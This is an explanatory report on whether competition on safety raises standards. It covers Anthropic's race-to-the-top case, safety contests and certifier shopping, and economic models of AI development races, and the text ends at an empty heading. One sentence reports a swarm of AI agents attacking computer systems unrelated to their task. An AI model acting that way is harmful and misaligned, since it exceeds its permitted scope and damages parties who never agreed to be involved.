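# Whether competition on safety raises standards: evidence from safety contests, voluntary certification and AI developers

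## What a race to the top in safety would mean

A race to the top in safety is competition in which each firm's safer conduct leads its rivals to become safer too. In a race to the bottom, firms or the bodies that certify them lower safety to win business. People used these terms in debates about taxes, labour law and pollution long before modern AI. In the 2020s, "race to the top" became a slogan in AI, mostly because of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

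Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its leaders believe that AI could do enormous damage, and the race to the top is a large part of their justification for building it anyway. Anthropic lists igniting such a race among its company values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company can lower the risk from everybody's models as well as its own, making the world safer than if the company had never existed.

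Amodei gives several ways a race to the top could happen. Other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Published risk analyses help the public supervise the industry. Responsible practices also attract good recruits, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He adds that a race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

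Amodei gave an example in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said Anthropic had worked for three or four years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, with no commercial use for it. Other companies then set up their own teams, some because the work inspired them and some because they didn't want to look irresponsible. Anthropic no longer stood out, so it had to find something new to do. That last step would make this a race rather than the spread of one good idea. But the account comes only from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it, and hiring an interpretability team does not in itself make a rival's models safer.

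The hope for a race to the top in safety goes back at least to September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety policy from a major developer, a set of published rules on which safeguards a company's models need at each level of capability. As Anthropic presented it, the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models whenever the safeguards fell behind. A company that wanted to keep scaling would have to solve the safety problems first, and if all the leading developers adopted such a standard, they might compete to solve them. Six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and hoped that companies and countries would both build on each other's ideas.

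An early reader of the policy asked which past industry shows a race to the top working, and whether the pressure would come from customers, regulators or the company's own wish to scale. The reader granted that the policy could do some good without a precedent, but thought that having one would affect how likely the plan was to succeed. That seems about the right weight to give historical precedent.

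In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic likened the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. The comparison is slightly awkward because governments require much of this testing, so aviation's safety record is partly a result of law. Anecdotes from the car industry are also mixed. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in a 1956 safety campaign and got no competitive edge from it, while Volvo let the whole industry use its three-point belt in 1959. The Volvo anecdote doesn't show whether other makers then fitted the belt because Volvo had shown them up, because buyers asked for it, or because governments insisted. We would need to know that to judge whether competition raised standards.

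### Who bears the harm

The standard reason to doubt that competition will produce safety is that some harms, called externalities, fall on people outside the sale. If a power station's smoke damages the lungs of people who buy no electricity from it, neither the station nor its customers have much reason to pay for a filter.

Many AI failures, however, hurt the customer, who then complains, as when a chatbot invents facts or a coding tool deletes files. Steven Adler (2025) is sceptical overall in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, but he accepts that such complaints put real pressure on developers, and that once one finds a fix, its competitors have to hurry to match it. Rinehart (2026) goes further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. In response to the common fear that competition to release models will lead companies to skimp on testing, he argues that the same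 competition has created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, that is, for making models act as people intend.

This is convincing for defects that the buyer notices, but much less so for the harms that worry Anthropic most. A firm that uses a model to draft contracts gains nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen, and a biologist with a legitimate question may find the safeguard a nuisance. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported Amodei's remark that rivals sometimes use this point to sell against Anthropic. So when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, someone besides the ordinary customer has to press for safety, which is presumably why recruits play such a large part in Amodei's account. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and offers the race to the top as a counterweight,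 so the dispute is over which force is stronger, and for which harms.

### Scores, certificates and certifiers

"Competing on safety" can describe three quite different arrangements, and evidence about one of them may tell us little about the others.

In a safety contest, firms or worksites volunteer to be ranked by a safety score, and the organiser rewards the best. What the contest encourages depends on the score. An injury count is based on reported injuries, usually divided by hours worked. It measures what people care about, but a firm can improve it by reporting fewer injuries as well as by hurting fewer workers. A condition score comes from an inspection of present conditions and practices, such as whether guard rails are up and workers are wearing helmets. The most important example in this report is the TR index, used on Finnish building sites, which is the percentage of inspected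 items that the observer finds correct. A condition score is harder to improve by not reporting problems, but it helps only if the items on the list are the ones that cause accidents.

In certification, a separate body, the certifier, states that a firm or its product meets a written standard, which serves as a pass mark. Firms compete for the certificate because a client may demand it or because a rival already has it. In a contest, the leader has to keep improving as long as somebody is close behind. By contrast, a certificate gives a firm just below the pass mark a strong reason to improve, but it gives a firm comfortably above the mark no reason to improve further.

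Certifiers also compete with one another. In many industries the firm chooses its certifier and pays the fee, so certifiers have to attract the firms they judge. This permits certifier shopping, in which a firm chooses the certifier most likely to approve it. A certifier that fails too many applicants may lose them to a more lenient one. But a certificate that everybody knows is worthless is hard to sell, so a certifier has some reason to protect its reputation. Many industries add accreditation, under which a higher body checks and licenses the certifiers. A race to the top among firms can happen at the same time as a race to the bottom among their certifiers. This would look like success from outside because more firms would be certified, even though the certificates would mean less.

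The race Amodei describes most resembles a safety contest, but it has no organiser, agreed score or fixed prize. Recruits, customers and journalists each judge developers by whatever they happen to notice. A frontier safety policy is not a certificate, because the developer writes the standard itself.

### The best, the average and the worst firm

Suppose ten firms each have a safety score out of 100. Two score 90, six score 75 and two score 40, for an average of 71. An industry association then starts a contest with a prize for the winner. The top two firms compete for it and reach 98. The middle six want to look respectable and climb to 80. The bottom two do nothing, because they would still come last with 50 points, and they may not have entered at all. The top score has risen by eight points and the average by almost five, to 75.6, but the lowest score has not changed.

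Whether this contest "raised standards" depends on which of those figures is used, so evidence about any contest or certificate needs to show what happened to the best firms, the average and the worst. The floor, which is the lowest level of safety found or allowed among all firms, can stay the same while the leaders improve a lot.

Adler objects to relying on a race to the top because pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. That, he argues, requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. He points out that Meta published a safety policy 17 months after Anthropic did. To his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that the race is enough by itself. Still, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came fairly close to claiming that it sets a minimum standard. In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a WIRED report from December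 2025, she compared the company's disclosures about its models' weaknesses to a car maker's crash tests, and said that Anthropic's products were in effect setting "minimum safety standards". But a safe product sets a minimum only if buyers refuse less safe ones, and they have little reason to do so when the harm falls on others.

Imitation can also lower standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the third version of Anthropic's policy by the AI governance research institute GovAI, expressed hope that other companies would copy the new risk reports, but also worry that they would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

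Which measure matters most depends on the kind of harm. In construction, one firm's accidents do not make another's worse, so the average, weighted by the number of workers, is a good guide to how many people get hurt. If a single developer's failure could be a catastrophe for everyone, a good average offers little reassurance, and the worst firm deserves most of the attention. Identifying the worst firm also requires considering how powerful its model is, because a careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with a very powerful model.

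### Firms that were safer to begin with

The most common pitfall in this kind of evidence is the selection effect, a difference that arises because safer firms choose to join rather than because joining makes them safer.

Certified firms can have fewer injuries than uncertified ones even if certification prevents none. Suppose there are twenty building firms of equal size. Ten are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and ten are careless and have 6. Eight of the careful firms and two of the careless ones then get a new safety certificate, but nobody changes anything on site. The certified firms average 2.8 injuries and the others 5.2, so a newspaper could truthfully report that certified firms have 46% fewer injuries.

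The opposite mistake gets less attention. Suppose the certificate works just as a believer in the race to the top would predict. The certified firms improve, and the uncertified ones, afraid of losing contracts, improve by the same amount.

| Injuries a year per 100 workers | Certified firms | Uncertified firms | Gap | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Everybody improves | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

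The gap is the same in both cases, so a simple comparison of members with non-members cannot show whether there is a race to the top.

Comparing each firm with its own past helps only partly, because firms often join a scheme when other things are changing too, such as when a new safety manager arrives, or after a terrible year that was unlikely to be repeated anyway. The most reliable solution is a trial in which researchers choose at random which firms join. To measure the effect on rivals, they would have to choose whole towns or trades at random, so that some groups of competitors have the scheme and others don't.

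### Why construction and mining, and how AI differs

Construction and mining are natural places to look for evidence because injuries there are frequent and can be counted. A builder with 1,000 workers and 3 injuries per 100 workers a year has 30 injuries a year. A researcher has a fair chance of detecting a drop to 20, at least across many such firms, and there are thousands of firms to compare. The records also cover many years. Finland's construction safety contests, for instance, go back to 1991.

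AI has almost none of these advantages. Anthropic aimed its first policy at catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). Nobody can keep a yearly count of such events. If safer practices cut the chance of one from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in ten years would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so we would learn next to nothing from an uneventful decade about whether the practices had worked. AI developers therefore have to compete on something like a condition score, and it is not clear what that score should cover. Builders know that people fall from roofs, whereas Amodei told the 2023 summit that AI was more like a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously acquire some dangerous power, such as firing a rocket.

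There are also few firms. Before the Paris AI summit of 2025, Anthropic counted a little over 16 frontier companies that had committed to safety plans. With so few, one company's change of mind can look like a trend, and hardly any companies are left to form a comparison group. But a small group of companies can watch each other far more closely than thousands of builders can, which might make imitation faster.

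AI also differs from construction in who gets hurt. An injured bricklayer works on the site, and the employer usually bears part of the cost through compensation, lost time and difficulty hiring. AI can harm people who have no dealings with the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the systems' owners had not agreed to take part. So if safety contests work among builders, they work where employers already have an incentive to prevent harm that AI developers partly lack.

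A leading AI developer can hasten the arrival of more dangerous models, whereas a contractor who wins a safety prize does not bring forward a more dangerous generation of buildings. Amodei accepts that a company in the lead does more to raise its rivals' standards, but also accelerates the field. A developer could make all its rivals more careful and still leave the world at greater risk if it brought dangerous models forward by enough.

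## Models of firms that compete on safety

The standard economic model of a contest comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary can triple on the day he becomes president, although he is no more skilled than the day before. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, and that the hope of winning it makes people work hard for years beforehand. The same reasoning applies to two firms that compete for a safety prize.

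Each firm chooses how much effort, e, to put into safety. Effort costs the firm k·e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and a higher k makes safety more expensive. A firm's score is its effort plus luck. The firm with the higher score wins a prize worth W, and the loser gets nothing.

Firm 1 wins if its lead in effort, e₁ − e₂, is larger than the amount by which luck favours firm 2. Call that amount the noise difference, and let g be its probability density, which measures how likely each value is. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two scores would otherwise have been almost level, so it raises firm 1's chance of winning at the rate g(e₁ − e₂). The firm keeps adding effort until the last bit gains it exactly what it costs:

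W·g(e₁ − e₂) = k·e₁

Firm 2 makes the same calculation. Since the firms are identical, they choose the same effort, the difference between them is zero, and

e = W·g(0)/k

Suppose the prize is worth 10, k is 1, and the noise difference is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. Its density is 1/10, so each firm chooses an effort of 10 × 1/10 = 1. With a less accurate score, the noise difference might range from −10 to 10. The density falls to 1/20 and effort falls to 0.5. The prize hasn't changed, but luck now has more influence on who wins, so extra effort raises a firm's chance of winning by less. Injury counts at small firms are an example of a noisy score.

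The firms themselves do better with the noisier score. Each wins half the time with either score, but spends less on trying to win when the score is noisier. After costs, a firm expects to gain 4.875 from the noisy contest and 4.5 from the accurate one. If an organiser lets the firms write the rules, they will probably choose a noisy score.

Noise that affects every site alike, such as a harsh winter that causes extra accidents, doesn't change the ranking, which is an advantage of contests over fixed targets. The formula fails if there is too little noise. If the noise difference ranged only from −1 to 1, the formula would give an effort of 5, which costs 12.5, for an even chance of winning 10. Either firm would do better to give up, so this outcome isn't stable. Few safety scores are accurate enough to cause this problem.

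Effort depends on the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. If the loser receives a consolation prize worth 6, the gap shrinks from 10 to 4 and effort falls from 1 to 0.4, even though the organiser pays out more.

### Leaders and laggards

Both firms work harder only to win the prize, so this is not yet a race to the top. In the example, luck is uniformly distributed, so neither firm's best choice depends on what the other does.

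Luck more often follows a bell-shaped distribution, in which small differences are more likely than large ones. A trailing firm that catches up then makes a close finish more likely, which gives the leader a reason to work harder. But if the leader pulls further ahead, a close finish becomes less likely and the trailing firm works less. This counts against the claim that a safety leader raises other firms' standards.

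If one firm starts far enough ahead, neither makes any effort. Suppose firm 1's existing practices give it a head start of 6 points, and luck can shift the result by at most 5. Firm 1 wins without doing anything. Firm 2 would have to spend more than its small chance of winning is worth, so it doesn't try either. Ji, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Research on the Tournament Incentive Mechanism of the Safety Behavior*, applied the tournament model to construction workers and likewise concluded that unequal ability weakens effort. They suggest grouping workers of similar ability, though their paper is also purely theoretical. Lazear and Rosen considered handicaps and separate leagues, but warned that weak contestants would also want to enter the top league, so an organiser has to sort them by something like past results.

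Amodei's argument also relies on rivals copying published safety techniques, which in the model lowers k. Suppose firm 1 finds a method that halves the cost of safety. If it publishes the method, both firms raise their effort from 1 to 2. If it keeps the method secret, only its own effort rises. Everyone else should want firm 1 to publish, but it expects to gain 4 after costs if it publishes and 5 if it keeps the secret, because it would then win 60% of the time. A developer may still publish its safety research because it cares about the outcome or because openness attracts recruits, but wanting to win a safety contest is a reason not to publish.

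### Safety that the score leaves out

The models so far assume that the score measures all of a firm's safety effort, if imprecisely. Real scores cover only part of it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding only the measured part can be worse than rewarding nothing. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not his attention to detail. The builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into finishing on time. If a job done without any care is worthless, the owner should offer no bonus.

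By the same logic, a site could win a prize for its guard rails while becoming more dangerous, if dust is the bigger hazard and the inspector doesn't score it.

That case is extreme because the builder is indifferent between the two tasks. More generally, ignoring the cost of making people bear risk, the best reward for scored effort is its value minus the value of the unscored effort it displaces. Suppose an hour spent on guard rails is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of dust control. If an hour of dust control is worth 4, the best reward for the hour on guard rails is 3 − 2 = 1. If an hour of dust control is worth 6 or more, the organiser should not reward guard rails at all.

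If work on one hazard makes work on the other easier, as when a foreman checking guard rails also notices the dust, the reward should instead be above 3. Whether a partial score helps therefore depends on whether scored and unscored safety compete for the same attention, which theory can't settle. At AI developers they plausibly do, since a researcher who spends the month improving a model's result on a published safety test is not spending it on dangers that nobody has a test for. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A large developer could do this, but it would still have to decide how many people to put on each.

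### When the prize goes to speed

Both models assume that somebody pays for safety. Most models of AI development instead assume that the first developer to finish wins the prize, and that safety slows a developer down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The model also includes how much teams mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

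If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity raises the chosen safety level to 1 and eliminates the risk.

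Here μ plays the role that luck played in the tournament. When capabilities vary widely, cutting safety seldom changes who wins, so teams cut it less. Uncertainty therefore makes a speed race safer, although it undermines a safety contest. Information about rivals makes the race riskier. If the two teams in the example learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because close rivals know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

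In this model, adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For safety to rise in general, precautions would have to slow teams down less or help them win, or the teams would have to care less about which of them succeeds.

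*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

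The same model contains the most encouraging result for Anthropic. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, which is a race to the top in the full sense. However, this result depends heavily on the commitment being credible, and a developer that writes its own safety policy can also change it.

How far would the rivals slow down? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers some illustrative numbers. Three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. An earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab costs all of them everything they have at stake. A lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

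N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed all three labs equally, nobody would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
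|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| All three must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab almost stops, the other two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule limits all three | 0.06% | 6% |

A single lab that gives up nearly all its capability research therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, about 27% of what the common rule achieves. That reduction is meaningful, but it takes a very large sacrifice and leaves the two rivals far less careful than the leader. A modest slowdown might have a less than proportional effect, since rivals in this scenario don't respond at all to a very small one, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

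Rivals also offset some of the benefit of better safety techniques by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and no lab changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%.

These figures are not forecasts. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the input is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the reward for arriving early explains less of the difference between racing and coordination. The assumption to change is that labs benefit from being early. In the model, one way to change it is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately so that none can get ahead, though real labs publish late and leave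 things out.

### Rivals that can watch each other

In both Armstrong's and Gan's models, a developer chooses only once. Real developers can see much of what their rivals do and change their choices, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each develop their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Development by whichever firm is ahead risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Eventually this risk outweighs the extra profit from going further, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep developing until a disaster occurs, and neither can gain by stopping alone. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other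 would never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome.

In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety:

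- If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety, and either pattern can sustain itself.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace can sustain itself but all-out racing can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress makes a given capability safer, and it also makes restraint easier because it lowers both thresholds.

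I think the middle range is the best theoretical case for one company's example making a difference, because the same two firms facing the same danger could settle into either pattern. But a firm can't choose the pattern alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. A company with some conscience might accept a loss that small. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this range, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

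Armstrong and colleagues reached an apparently contradictory finding, that information is dangerous, but in their model teams learn who is ahead and have no later chance to respond. Here, firms learn whether a rival has stopped cooperating and can retaliate. This looks more like the situation of AI developers, which release new models repeatedly, but the model of Armstrong and colleagues could fit the end of a race that one developer is about to win.

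Low danger is the worrying case because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm counts only its own lost profits. A risk that the public would find intolerable can therefore be too small to make the firms hold back. They would find it easier to hold back if they also counted harm to others. The firms in this model also don't compete to do better safety research, which proceeds at the same rate whatever they do. The model supports the idea that rivals might slow down together, which is only part of what advocates of a race to the top have in mind.

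### What a safety prize has to beat

AI developers face rewards for both safety and speed, and the tournament formula gives a rough idea of how they would divide their effort. Suppose the winner on speed gets 30, the noise difference ranges from −5 to 5, and the cost of effort depends only on the total. An extra unit of effort on speed is then worth 30 × 1/10 = 3. If safety is scored just as accurately and carries a prize of 10, an extra unit of effort on safety is worth 1, so all the effort goes to speed. The safety prize would have to be above 30 to attract any effort, or above 60 if its score were twice as noisy. Effort would shift more gradually if different people worked on speed and safety, but it would still depend on how these returns compare.

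Where buyers have little reason to provide that prize, it could come from an insurer that would have to pay the victims' claims or from a regulator that decides who may sell.

The score also has to be accurate, which means separating effort from luck and covering the hazards that matter. For AI, covering the hazards is probably harder. All these models assume that the scorer is honest, which is optimistic where certifiers compete for clients.

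Finally, the firm that does worst on safety has to lose something as a result. A builder that ranks last on safety but wins the contract on price has no reason to change, and neither does an AI developer that ranks last but gets to market before its rivals. The loss could be a fine, a higher insurance premium, a lost customer or a delay to the next release. It also has to apply to firms that don't enter the contest, because otherwise the least safe of them can avoid it by staying out.

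## Models of certifiers that compete for clients

A certifier that depends on fees from the firms it judges is tempted to be lenient. But it has to weigh the fee it would earn now by passing a bad applicant against the fees it could lose later if buyers stopped trusting its certificates.

Suppose 100 firms apply for a certificate each year. A strict certifier would pass 60 of them and a lax one 90, and each successful applicant pays a fee of 1. There is a 10% chance that an accident or a journalist exposes a lax certifier, which then loses all its future income. If there is only one certifier and its future income is worth 400, being lax would earn it an extra 30 in fees but create an expected loss of 0.1 × 400 = 40, so it stays strict.

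If two certifiers split the same market, each has 50 applicants and future income worth 200. A certifier that turns lax passes 45 of its own applicants instead of 30, a gain of 15. It can also pass 15 of the 20 applicants that its strict rival fails, which adds another 15. The total gain is still 30, but the expected loss is now only 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the certifier turns lax.

Adding more certifiers makes this worse. The first to become lax always gains 30, because it can take on every borderline firm, whichever certifier rejected it. Meanwhile, its future income shrinks with its market share.

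| Equal-sized certifiers | Gain from turning lax | Expected loss | Chance of exposure needed to keep them strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | above 7.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | above 15% |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | above 30% |

Even a monopoly certifier can gain from being lax if laxness is rarely exposed. With a 1% chance of exposure, it faces an expected loss of only 4 against a gain of 30. This is a serious problem for certificates against rare disasters, because years can pass before an event shows that a certificate was worthless.

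One lax certifier is enough to lower the standard for the whole market. If its rival stays strict, 90 of the 100 firms still get certified, 30 by the strict certifier and 60 by the lax one. The strict certifier may not follow, because turning lax would win back only the 15 firms it now fails, at a risk of 20. But if firms learn which certifier is easier and all go there first, the strict one loses all its clients and would gain 45 by matching its rival.

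### Rating agencies

Most published models of this problem are about credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay and collect most of their fees from those same borrowers. In *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010), investors don't know whether an agency is honest or will approve anything for money. They revise their opinion of the agency as the projects it approved succeed or fail.

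Suppose half of all projects are good, good projects succeed 80% of the time, and bad ones always fail. Investors think there is a 50% chance that the agency is honest, and that a dishonest agency would approve every bad project. After one approved project fails, they lower the chance that the agency is honest to 14%, even if it is honest and was just unlucky.

Competition has two opposite effects in Camanho and colleagues' model of rating agencies. An agency with a better reputation than its rival wins business that the rival can't get, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the agencies also share future business, so each has less to lose by approving a bad project, while the fee for doing so doesn't shrink. Camanho and colleagues found that the second effect is usually stronger, so two agencies inflate their ratings more than one would. Competition helps most when the two have similar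 reputations, because a small slip can then make an agency lose its lead. Each borrower in this model can approach only one agency, so competition can lower standards even without certifier shopping.

Shopping for a certifier can lower standards even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes 20% of dangerous products, the certifiers' mistakes are independent, and firms can hide failed attempts. A firm with a dangerous product then has a 20% chance of getting a certificate if it can try one certifier, 36% if it can try two, and 49% if it can try three.

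*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both ratings shopping and deliberate ratings inflation. The borrower sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay the agency to publish it. Some investors recognise inflated ratings, while others believe them. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but the borrower buys only the favourable ratings, and under a broad range of assumptions the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

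Rating inflation in this model is worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults damage the agency's reputation. For a safety certifier, a long stretch without accidents is probably the equivalent of a boom. Agencies also rate large or repeat customers more generously, which would matter in an industry with few firms to certify.

### Why a firm might want a strict certifier

Firms don't always look for the most lenient certifier. A tougher one is less likely to endorse their product, but its endorsement persuades more people. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. Certifiers in their model differ in how much they favour the applicant over the users of its product, and they can demand changes to the product before endorsing it.

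Suppose buyers want to be at least 75% sure that a product is safe. Both certifiers pass every safe product, but the tough one also passes 20% of unsafe products and the friendly one 60%. If buyers start out 50% sure, the firm needs the tough certifier, whose approval raises their confidence to 83%. The friendly certifier's approval would raise it only to 63%. If buyers start out 70% sure, the friendly certifier's approval is enough, because it raises their confidence to 80%. The firm has an 88% chance of getting that approval and only a 76% chance of getting the tough certifier's, so it chooses the friendly one.

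This matches a result of Lerner and Tirole's, that more attractive offerings go to friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) reported a similar pattern among bodies that set technical standards, where those friendlier to a technology's sponsors required fewer concessions and tended to handle better standards. So a lenient certifier may have good clients. Firms with the best reputations may also get the least scrutiny, which is worrying if those reputations are out of date.

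Lerner and Tirole even found cases in which regulating this choice can't help or does harm. But their argument assumes that users care whether the product is good and have some idea how tough each certifier is. When a product harms people other than its users, a tougher certificate may not win the firm any extra customers.

### Rival labels

Certifiers can also compete by writing different standards. In 1993, a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which labels wood from well-managed forests. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association, an industry body, started a more flexible label. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models this kind of rivalry. The campaign group sets its standard to maximize total environmental improvement, while the industry sets its own to maximize total profit.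 The model assumes that nobody cheats and that consumers understand both labels perfectly.

In the main numerical example, a product with improvement s earns an extra ln(1 + s), and the improvement costs the firm θ × s. Firms' values of θ are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The campaign group sets a standard of 9 whether or not it has a rival. The industry would set a standard of about 2.2 if it were the only certifier, but about 1.5 when it competes.

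| Labels on offer | Firms meeting the campaign group's standard | Firms meeting the industry's standard | Average improvement, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's only | 15.6% | none | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | none | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 8.4% | 42.3% | 1.40 |

When the industry label arrives, a firm with θ = 0.2 switches to it from the stricter label, because it earns 0.62 with the industry label and only 0.50 with the stricter one. A firm with θ = 0.4, which couldn't afford the stricter label, now joins the industry label. The two changes cancel exactly, so the average stays the same. About half as many firms as before meet the high standard, roughly a third of all firms start doing something, and half still do nothing.

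The exact balance comes from the even spread of costs. In other simulations, a second label tended to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, since it gave the others a standard they could meet. It tended to do harm when firms had similar costs, or when most could improve cheaply, because the two labels then competed for firms that the stricter one could have certified. Whenever the campaign group responded by loosening its own standard, the total improvement fell. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may therefore be more useful early in an industry's development than later, as most firms learn to improve cheaply.

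The effect of competition also depends on whether labels are pass/fail or have several grades, such as silver and gold. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) compares the two. Competition between pass/fail labels may raise environmental protection, but competition between graded labels always gives less protection than the campaign group would achieve alone. This is presumably because a campaign group with two grades can already offer a suitable grade to both strong and weak firms.

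Even without a rival, a certifier that offers two grades faces a trade-off between the standard it sets for the leaders and the one it sets for the rest. In this model, firms with low costs settle for the basic grade if the two standards add up to more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 10, a basic standard of 2 allows a top standard of up to 8, but a basic standard of 4 allows only 6.

### Certificates that are partly luck

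Firms may also prefer an inaccurate certifier to an accurate one. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) models two sellers who compete on price, where the one whose product looks better can charge for the difference. If both products have a quality of 90 and the certificates are accurate, buyers see no difference and competition drives profits to zero. An inaccurate certifier might by chance score one at 95 and the other at 85, and the seller with the higher score then makes a profit.

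Inaccuracy also makes buyers trust the scores less, so a seller with a truly better product can charge less for it. If buyers care only about average quality, this disadvantage always outweighs the benefit of inaccuracy, and sellers earn more with accurate certificates. If buyers particularly dislike getting less than they expected, inaccurate certificates can be more profitable. They were also more profitable in the laboratory experiments, especially when the products were of similar quality. Firms in a safety contest can prefer a noisy score because it lets them spend less on effort, and here they can also prefer it because noise softens price competition.

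### Accreditation

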